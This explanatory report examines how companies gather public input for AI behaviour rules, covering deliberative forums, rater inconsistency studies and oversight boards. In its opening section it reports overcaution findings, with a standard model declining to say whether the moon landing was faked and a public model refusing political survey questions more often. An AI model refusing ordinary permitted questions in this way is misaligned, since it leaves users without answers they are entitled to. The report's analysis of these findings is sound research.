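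The models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 per cent for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, race and religion. Human raters, who made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, found no clear difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, the standard model was ahead by 22 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This measure is labelled "harmfulness" in one of the paper's tables, which would reverse the result, but the difference is small either way.

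The public and standard models differed in what they refused to answer, which is the finding most relevant to content policy. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public model refused survey questions about political opinions more often than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on objectivity explains both results, since being objective can mean giving evidence about the moon landing and withholding opinions about politics. People who voted for impartiality may not have expected it to produce more refusals.

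The moon landing example comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models, so it doesn't show how often the models differ in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. But they trained a comparison model, so they could link public input to changes in behaviour more directly than OpenAI could in its 2025 exercise. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added a disability rights principle from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

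### Letting people think before they judge

Polis voters see one statement at a time and don't have to consider the arguments against it. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public. They then provide balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions, let participants question experts and repeat the survey. If a control group answers both surveys without taking part, the organisers can estimate how much the event changed people's opinions.

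Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in October 2023 for a Community Forum on generative AI, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human-like chatbots should be. Afterwards, most accepted that chatbots could use a person's past conversations to improve replies, and could behave in human-like ways, as long as users were informed.

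The condition about informing users is more useful to a policy writer than the approval, because it can go straight into a rule. But the participants answered survey questions and didn't draft a policy, so Meta's staff still had to decide what informing users would involve. The organisers also had considerable influence because they chose the proposals and provided the briefing. A briefing on war fiction that opened with a novelist's complaint might lead to different opinions from one that opened with a trauma specialist's warning.

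Another method helps people to reflect individually. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* reports a trial, funded by OpenAI, with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. They considered divisive situations, such as a user asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. The process looks for the values behind their answers and combines those that participants consider wisest into a "moral graph", which maps the values that should guide the model in each situation. Two people who disagree about abortion may agree that a frightened teenager needs someone who will listen, so the method can find common ground that a vote on abortion would miss. The moral graph describes how the model should approach a conversation, so a company would still need a separate rule about what the model must not produce.

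### Building rules from decided cases

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than a general rule, and a rule is easier to understand alongside cases it covers. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every situation and needs something like case law to settle the difficult ones. The document therefore includes worked examples, some in pairs that differ in one detail. The model should refuse to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a flatmate, but it may write "no parents". It should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants help building one.

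OpenAI's staff decide these examples. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for the public to decide them. Researchers collect real questions that people might ask an AI system in a field such as law. Experts identify the details that should affect the answer, and a language model varies those details to create new cases. Members of the public then judge the cases and improve them. The decided cases can serve as precedents, or someone can draft a rule that fits them.

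For the gore rule, the two drafts that fitted the original ranking would give different results as soon as the cases varied:

| Case | "Allow graphic violence in fiction" | "Allow graphic violence when an adult asks" |
|---|---|---|
| An adult novelist wants the wounds shown | Full scene | Full scene |
| An adult wants a description of wounds with no story | Not allowed | Full description |
| A 14-year-old wants the wounds shown in a war story | Full scene | Not allowed |
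| An adult wants a story in which a named neighbour is mutilated | Full scene | Full scene |

The first rule is too strict if participants would allow the second case, and also too permissive if they would refuse the third. The rules agree on the fourth case, but it is still useful because participants who object to it have found an exception that both rules need. The neighbour is a third party, someone affected by the content who did not ask for it.

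*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets a group turn its own judgements into written rules. Members propose a rule, discuss and vote on cases it covers, and revise the rule when its results seem wrong. In a field study, students on two university courses used it to write course policies. They reached more consensus and produced better-supported policies than students using a version that didn't guide them to use cases. Students on a course know one another and have to live under the policies they write, so strangers writing rules for a worldwide product might not put in the same effort.

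The method also depends on which cases people see. A group that never sees the case about the neighbour will probably approve a rule without an exception for real people. Each decision also adds work, because a new exception may conflict with cases the group has already decided.

### Who wrote the rule, and who checked it?

The methods differ most in how far participants stay involved after giving their first opinion.

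| Method | What participants saw | Who drafted the rule | Whether participants checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Four replies to each request | A reasoning model or a researcher, then OpenAI's staff | No |
| CoVal | The same replies, with criteria to rate | OpenAI and participants wrote criteria; a language model merged them for the core version | Partly: they ranked replies rewritten to fit the criteria |
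| Collective Constitutional AI | Short statements, many by other participants | Mostly participants; researchers merged and reworded their statements | No |
| Meta's Community Forum | Briefing materials, proposals and other people's arguments | No one; the forum produced survey results | They reconsidered their own answers, but had no draft rule to check |
| PolicyCraft | Draft rules and cases | Participants | Yes, by testing rules on cases and revising them |

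Checking the rules with participants matters most when the drafter has had to interpret what they meant, as OpenAI did. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI at least voted on sentences that resemble the final principles, but they had no chance to object to how researchers merged those sentences or to the refusals that resulted.

A company could also check a change to one rule by showing a new sample of people the old and new versions, with the replies each would produce in half a dozen cases, and asking which version they would choose. Participants would not need to read the whole behaviour document. For a new gore rule, the cases should include some replies under the new version that many people will dislike, such as wounds described with no story around them. If participants see only the novelist's scene, they can approve the rule without knowing what else it allows.

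## Do the answers people give reflect settled preferences?

If a company asks people to choose between two versions of a rule about gore in fiction, nearly everyone will pick one, including people who have never thought about the subject. Some of them choose without having an opinion, some form an opinion while answering, and some answer a different question from the one the company meant to ask.

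### No opinion, a new opinion or a different question

Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer given by someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice running, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. If everyone either had a fixed view or answered at random, the share with a fixed view would be:

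share with a fixed view = 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30

Converse found that people's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers would have predicted the third better. The all-or-nothing model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power, but it fitted the answers to the other questions less well.

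Bad question wording was probably not the main reason the answers were unstable, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted answered the same questions about it much more consistently. Berinsky describes a later view, associated with the political scientists Stanley Feldman and John Zaller, that people usually hold several partly conflicting attitudes on an issue rather than a single true one.

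People can also construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. A student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic tested faced these two:

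| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

Both bets are worth about 385 points on average. The student chose B over A all three times, yet he bid more for A every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who bid start from the prize and adjust downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Such results led to the view, described in Slovic's *The construction of preference* (1995), that people often construct their preferences when asked about them rather than simply revealing ones they already had.

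Even people with firm opinions can interpret a question differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI replies on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But people agreed with each other much less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form (0.33 versus 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). This may be because each person had a steady but different idea of what "similar in meaning" requires.

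All three problems could affect ratings of the novelist's battlefield scene.

| Problem | What a company might see | Test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A rater picks the full scene on Monday and the toned-down one on Friday | Ask the same question again later |
| Constructed preference | A rater picks the full scene when the two are side by side, but scores the toned-down one higher when each appears alone | Change the wording, order or format |
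| Different readings | One rater calls the scene harmful because it is upsetting, and another calls it harmless because it teaches nobody to hurt anyone | Interview raters, or check whether groups that usually answer alike diverge on this question |

A company needs more than one of these tests. Repeating the choice between bets would not have revealed the student's contradiction, because he made the same choice every time.

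### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences before working on how to combine them. They reanalysed the PRISM scores for chatbot replies and the PluriHarms scores for requests, looking for cases where the same person had rated similar prompts differently.

To find similar prompts, they used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

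similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

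They then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified each pair partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that exchange.

| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
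| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

PluriHarms examined the effect of wording. Its 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of prompts, three of which the paper treats as equivalent. For those three, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

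### How much of this is real inconsistency?

The headline rates include many pairs that people had good reason to score differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and replies. In nearly all the others, the person scored two different replies to the same prompt. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 PRISM pairs, at the same similarity threshold. That rate hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between replies.

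Even the 44 exact repeats may not show opinions changing over time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. One of the exact repeats is a message thanking the chatbot for its "very helpful advice", answered with a remark about investing. The participant probably saw both copies on the screen together and had to pick one to continue with, since someone is unlikely to have typed that message in two separate conversations and got the same reply. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the replies they picked and 54.1 to the rest. Someone choosing between identical replies might give them different scores just to record the choice.

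This can't fully explain the responses to "Hello", because three scores for one model's reply require at least two screens. But three scores also form three pairs, so one person's reaction to "Hello" may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues labelled 25 of the 44 inconsistent repeat pairs in PRISM as non-attitudes, which is 57 per cent of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. Eighteen of the 25 were generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and the other seven were factual. Only four of the 44 pairs involved contested values, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. The results are therefore a good reason for a company to ignore fine differences in scores for greetings, but little evidence that people lack opinions about gore or erotica.

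The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem, because embeddings can place two requests on the same topic close together even when they differ in ways that matter to a content policy. In one of the seven pairs, one prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score the prompts differently in four of the pairs, and in their detailed analysis they count a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. By that standard, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs were consistent.

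The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence, though a single researcher decided that they were equivalent. One pair consisted of a question about which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and another about where its chief executive studied. These questions are equally harmless but differ in meaning. The reactor requests are closer in meaning, but "maximize reactor power output" may sound more like ordinary engineering than "ignoring alarms" does.

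Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with wording and content. But passing a few checks doesn't prove that someone read all 150 PluriHarms requests carefully, and tired people may be especially likely to react to an alarming word. The student's bets are stronger evidence that attentive people can contradict themselves, because he contradicted himself in the same direction three times.

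### When errors lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues also ranked the PluriHarms raters by how much each person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm. They split the raters at the median, and the more inconsistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points lower. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

If these lower scores are errors, collecting more ratings won't remove them. When individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, random error typically puts the average of five raters off by about 13 points and the average of 500 raters off by only 1.3. But if half the raters score everything 13.2 points too low, the average will be 6.6 points too low however many people take part. A filter based on that average would let through some requests that people with settled views consider harmful.

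Filtering out the less consistent half of raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' study would shift the overall average score by about 6.6 points, not the more than 13 they report in their summary. Their figure of 13.2 is the gap between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves.

They also report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and used a score of 50 to separate harmful from harmless. According to their appendix, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure probably combines the two comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the judgement on about 11 per cent of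 prompts.

Some of those flips may be due to chance. PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, on which two random groups of five people will often disagree. Splitting the raters into random halves and repeating the comparison would show how many flips to expect when consistency plays no part.

### Would filtering remove legitimate views?

The lower scores are errors only if the inconsistent raters lack settled views, and the measure of inconsistency can't establish that. For each person and theme, it is:

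inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of their scores chosen at random

Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak, absent or unstable preferences. But someone who makes distinctions within a theme can also have a high ratio. Suppose two people rate five violent requests, three for fiction and two for help with real attacks, and random sets of five scores from either person have an average variance of 1,200.

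| Rater | Fiction | Real attacks | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 85, 90, 90 | 90, 95 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Judges by purpose | 10, 10, 10 | 90, 90 | 42 | 1,536 | 1.28 |

The second rater, who could be the novelist, follows a clear rule and would give the same scores next week. Filtering by this ratio would discard her ratings and keep those of the person who considers all violent content harmful. People like her would also lower the average harm score of the "inconsistent" half, so they could produce the negative correlation even if no rater had non-attitudes. PluriHarms is especially prone to this problem because its requests vary widely in harmfulness.

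A company might not realise it had removed these people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm scores, but that individual traits together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in those scores. The remaining raters could therefore have the same mix of ages, genders and politics as before but be noticeably less permissive.

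People can also hold real opinions but express them badly. Zaller later criticised his own influential account of public opinion for understating the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words in a survey.

Developers could keep everyone's ratings and use a richer statistical model, with separate settings for each rater's leniency and reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can account for much of the inconsistency, but object that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and faulty questions need different remedies. Their objection holds when raters give only one score per request, because a model can then estimate a rater's leniency but not whether it reflects a considered view. With repeated questions, the model could begin to distinguish considered leniency from other kinds, so richer models and better data collection work well together.

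Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering improves the trained system. A developer could test this by training one reward model on all the ratings and another on only the filtered ratings, then comparing how well each predicts the judgements of new people. These people should not be filtered, because testing only on those who passed the filter would give the model trained on filtered ratings an unfair advantage.

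### Four remedies and their costs

To check whether people answer consistently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8 per cent of the items each person rates be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this adds $250 to a $5,000 rating project. They also say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At a repeat rate of 5 per cent, that person would have to rate at least 300 items, but participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise reviewed at most 20 requests. In a public exercise like that one, repeats can show how unstable the group's answers are, but not which people to exclude.

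Asking people the same question again can also show which of their answers to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI replies twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. A company could likewise use only strong preferences without excluding any participants, although it would lose mild preferences that are real.

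If a company does exclude people, it should not rely on a single check. *ARAUS* (2022), a dataset of reactions to city sounds, used seven consistency checks and dropped only participants who failed more than three. The company also should not replace people with an AI rater just because the AI is more consistent. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model was more consistent than human raters at judging research papers, but warns that a model can reproduce the same bias every time.

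A company can test whether wording changes people's answers by randomly assigning them to different versions of a question and comparing the groups. This requires no extra ratings, but someone has to write the versions. Ghafouri and colleagues allow two to four hours for 1,000 pairs, or at most about 14 seconds a pair. That is far too little, given that some of the pairs they treat as equivalent are debatable. The evidence that wording matters is strong for gambles and surveys but thin for AI ratings, where it includes the three PluriHarms pairs and two pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues tested on 15 people.

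A "no opinion" button is easy to add, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which "don't know" options changed the results dramatically. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P-P Plot* (2020) suggests, from a single item with 24 ratings, that without such a button people may choose the middle of a scale to mean "I do not know". If someone rated the novelist's scene 50 for that reason, the company would misread the rating as a judgement that the scene is moderately harmful. But people can also click the button to save effort, including some who would have had an opinion after a minute's thought. The company should therefore publish the share of people who chose "no opinion" alongside the result.

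Giving people time to reflect is the most expensive remedy, because the company has to pay them to think and, ideally, to come back. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a thorough check, with repeats after one or two weeks and interviews with 10 to 20 raters, adds at least 50 per cent to the cost of a project. Deliberative polls show that people's opinions can change after discussion, but a changed opinion isn't necessarily more settled. Simon et al. (2008) note that people often change their preferences while making a decision, and repeat the view that people construct preferences rather than uncover them. On that view, the arguments people hear while reflecting will influence the preferences they form.

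A company can test whether it is worth paying raters to reflect. It could randomly choose some raters to receive the case for and against showing the wounds in the novelist's scene and a day to think. The others would answer at once. A month later, it would ask everyone the same question again. If reflection settles opinions, the first group should change their answers less often.

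## Whose preferences are collected, and who decides what follows from them?

Even if every rater had a settled opinion and reported it perfectly, a company would learn only the opinions of the people it asked, and its staff would still decide what to do about them. A company that says it has listened to its users may have heard from any of four groups.

| Group | How the company hears from them | Who is missing |
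|---|---|---|
| People who volunteer feedback | Thumbs, complaints, comments on published rules | Users who don't bother, or don't know they can |
| Paid raters | Surveys and preference interfaces | People who aren't on the recruiting platform or can't read the language of the task |
| All users | Interaction data | People who have left or never signed up |
| Everyone affected | Public consultations, complaints from third parties | People who don't know that AI content has affected them |

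Few users volunteer feedback, as Nam and colleagues found with Google's coding assistant. Those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed ratings of Anthropic's Claude. In its data for October 2024, 75.7 per cent of 42,857 ratings were positive, whereas in the Google study most messages with a clear tone were negative. The two products have different users, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat either ratings or tone as the opinion of all users.

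Interaction data covers all users, but it gives heavy users more weight. Suppose 10 per cent of users hold 100 conversations a month and the rest hold 5. The heavy users produce 69 per cent of the conversations. If 80 per cent of heavy users and 40 per cent of the others want graphic battle scenes written in full, a count of conversations shows 68 per cent in favour, while a count of people shows 44 per cent. Counting conversations is right for measuring how often refusals go wrong, but for a rule that applies to everyone, the company should average each person's data first. It also can't assume that heavy users want fewer restrictions, since in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey the heavier users in Germany rated safety as more important.

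Companies can choose their paid raters, but language often limits the choice. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias into its 2025 exercise, and PRISM's raters were also English speakers. Someone who uses a chatbot only in Bengali could not have taken part in either. People in Japan or Mexico who read English well may also differ from their neighbours in education and exposure to American media.

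The last group includes people without an account. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes evidence about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. A woman in such a picture may never have used the tool that made it, in which case no rating or usage log will record her objection.

### Do different groups see different harms?

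For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They balanced the pool across ethnic and age groups as far as they could, and had every rater judge every conversation. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 104 judgements of each conversation remained. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an unsafe rating.

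An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of the conversations. They labelled 30 per cent of all conversations unsafe when the majority said safe, and 4 per cent safe when the majority said unsafe.

Majority voting probably explains some of this gap. About a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", but if 40 of 104 people rate a conversation "unsafe", the majority verdict is still "safe". The experts' labels aren't a neutral standard either, because the same experts write the guidelines that raters follow.

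In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts paired with the images AI systems generated from them. Of these pairs, 450 might show bias, 300 might be sexually explicit and 250 might be violent. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks used five-point scales to score how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

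The table gives the chance that a rater from the first group scores an image as more harmful than a rater from the second does. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z (18–27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences between individuals are small, so a company that knows only that a rater is a woman can predict very little about how she will score a picture. The gaps between groups also shrink when people estimate other people's reactions, as they do when a company asks, "Would others find this harmful?"

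Small differences can still change decisions. Safety teams often collect only three to five ratings per item and average them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images of possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6 per cent, that the other raters would probably have passed. The researchers had picked images that people disagreed about, so the share would be lower in ordinary use.

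They also report that raters trained in safety policy missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. This result is partly due to how the images were selected. Each image had been submitted as unsafe, and the researchers gave priority to those that only one or two of five policy raters had also called unsafe, so the majority of policy raters had called those images safe. Two automated filters that played no part in the selection also missed many bias images, which is better evidence of a blind spot. But trained raters aren't always more lenient, since the experts in DICES were much stricter than the crowd.

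Members of a group also disagree with one another. Agreement among all DIVE raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even in the most cohesive group, Black members of Generation Z, raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, so one of them can't represent the rest.

Rastogi and colleagues also found that a language model could not stand in for people from a particular demographic group. They told a small Google model to rate images as, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X would. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.23 with those of the people it was imitating, compared with 0.02 when they gave it no demographic details. Larger models may do better, but a company would need ratings from real members of the group to find out.

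### What reweighting can and cannot fix

If some groups are too small in a sample, a company can count their answers more heavily:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of users but only 50 of 1,000 raters. Each rater from that group gets a weight of 4, and every other rater gets 0.84. If 70 per cent of the group and 30 per cent of the others consider an image harmful, the unweighted result is 32 per cent and the weighted result is 38 per cent, which is the correct figure for the population.

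The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 50 people. Statisticians measure the loss like this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In this example the 1,000 raters provide about as much precision as 679 equally weighted ones.

Estimates for a group lose much of their precision when it has very few raters. DICES has 13 multiracial raters. If they split evenly on a conversation, the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points either way, and each person accounts for almost 8 points of the group's result. Weighting can give their ratings more influence, but it doesn't add raters. DIVE has far more raters but spreads them over many images, so each of its 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image. Its data can show how a group tends to rate bias, but not what young Latinx men think of a particular image.

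To hear from enough people in small groups, a study can recruit more of them than a proportionate sample would include, as DIVE did, and then give their responses less weight when estimating the view of the whole population.

Weighting can't help if a group has no raters. It also assumes that the people who took part think like the members of their group who didn't. If only English-reading Brazilians can join, giving them more weight won't reveal what other Brazilians think. And a company can only weight by traits it has recorded. A sample that matches the population on age, gender and ethnicity may contain no novelists and nobody who has appeared in a sexual deepfake.

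### Who controls the questions and the result?

A perfectly representative sample can still have very little influence. Suppose a representative sample of 1,000 people takes part in an exercise on gore. If the company's staff include no requests for fiction, participants can't object to how the system treats novelists. If staff include a novelist's battlefield scene but offer only a refusal and three softened versions, participants can't choose the full scene. A summary of the answers such as "participants want care with violence" could describe people who asked for more context as well as people who asked for less blood. Whoever approves the final rule can also ignore the summary.

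In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI controlled all of these steps. OpenAI lists its choice of prompts as a limitation, because it shaped the feedback.

A funder can also set the agenda through its instructions to others. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, read the call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from six of the teams. OpenAI asked for methods that could work online at scale, with at least 500 participants, and sketched an example based on Polis. Most of the teams then built something similar, in which people vote on short statements.

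One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do. In that format, people propose solutions but don't describe their problems. To hear about problems instead, the two researchers held an informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata, who had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but these didn't bother the teachers. One teacher worried that if ChatGPT gave similar questions to teachers across the country, pupils would learn to predict the tests. The discussion shows that people can raise problems the organisers had not thought of if the format allows it, but the researchers found these teachers through personal contacts, so it doesn't show what Indian teachers in general think.

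### The charge of participation washing

Critics mainly worry that a company can use consultation to make its own decisions look like the public's. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They describe how some cities began to require public workshops before approving building projects, but experts held the workshops and then ignored the recommendations.

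Sloane and colleagues also object to treating clicks as participation. Users improve AI systems whenever they correct or rate them, often without knowing it and without pay. The researchers count this as work, and want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay those who agree. *Power to the People?* (2022) makes a similar point: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." By that standard, a company that trains on abandoned conversations is observing its users and shouldn't describe the result as public input.

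Other critics focus on who has the power to decide. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) objects that companies invite people to improve an AI product but not to decide whether anyone should build it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which discusses AI in public spaces, warns that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda.

OpenAI said in advance that the 2023 experiments it funded would not be binding, and its funding call cited a paper that warns about participation washing. The teams reported that OpenAI left them alone after funding them. But many had the impression that it wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group PopVox, who calls such exercises "market research" when nothing is at stake.

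OpenAI announced that participants in its 2025 exercise "largely agree with the Spec", although they had not read it. This is the kind of endorsement the critics are concerned about. However, OpenAI did change its rules on political content, and Anthropic added a principle on disability rights after its own public exercise. The consultations therefore had some effect, but in both cases the company decided which results would count. The critics have not shown how often consultation misleads the public or delays regulation, but they argue that nothing in the design would prevent it.

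### Why companies keep the final say

Companies can reasonably reply that they are responsible for what their systems do and know about risks that participants can't see. OpenAI gives the example of whether a model can reliably infer a user's intent. Study participants who judge the novelist's request know she is a novelist because the researchers told them, but a deployed model has only her word for it. Some advocates of participation partly agree with the companies. Members of Common Ground, one of the ten teams, told Moats and Ganguly that giving the public complete control would be a mistake, since people can't be expected to know both how AI works and how government works.

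The claim about responsibility is weaker than the one about hidden risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Most of the tools that Gao and colleagues examined also passed liability to their users. Companies have interests other than legal ones, too. One of the three goals in OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which could include avoiding bad publicity as well as meeting legal duties.

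Hidden risks justify letting the company veto dangerous proposals, but it should explain each veto unless the explanation would itself help someone cause harm. These risks are not a reason for the company to choose all the questions.

### Stronger forms, and what has been tried by late 2026

The mildest reform is for a company to publish its reasons for rejecting input. American federal agencies have a similar duty. As *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains, they must publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and respond to significant objections before making the rule final. But organisations with the money and expertise to keep commenting dominate this process. A company that copied it might hear mostly from campaign groups and large business customers, so it would still need a representative sample of the public.

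OpenAI partly met this standard in 2025 when it explained why it had declined proposals on tailored political content and erotica. Governments don't always do better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI policy in the United States, Colombia and Australia. All three governments acknowledged the comments they received, but neither the US nor Colombia documented how officials had responded to them.

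A second reform is to have an independent organisation run the exercise. In November 2025, Stanford held an Industry-Wide Forum with 503 people from the United States and India, supported by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says in *People Shaping AI* that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. The participants discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions.

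Under this arrangement, the companies no longer control the briefing but keep some control over the agenda. The lab's earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says the forum would take up questions the AI industry was already considering. Neither announcement mentions any commitment by the companies to adopt the results. The lab planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

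The main precedent for binding decisions is the Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts that Meta created to review decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts and must respond publicly to its broader recommendations. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations at least in part. Turner (2026) presents Meta's record of its responses to 326 recommendations in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

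Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with funding the company can't withdraw, members it can remove only for cause, and published reasons for every decision. They criticise Anthropic because its constitution for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and because the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of its directors, is secret. They have an obvious interest in promoting their own model, and the Board still depends on Meta, the company it oversees. Reuters (2026) reported in May that Meta had committed more money to keep the Board running through 2028.

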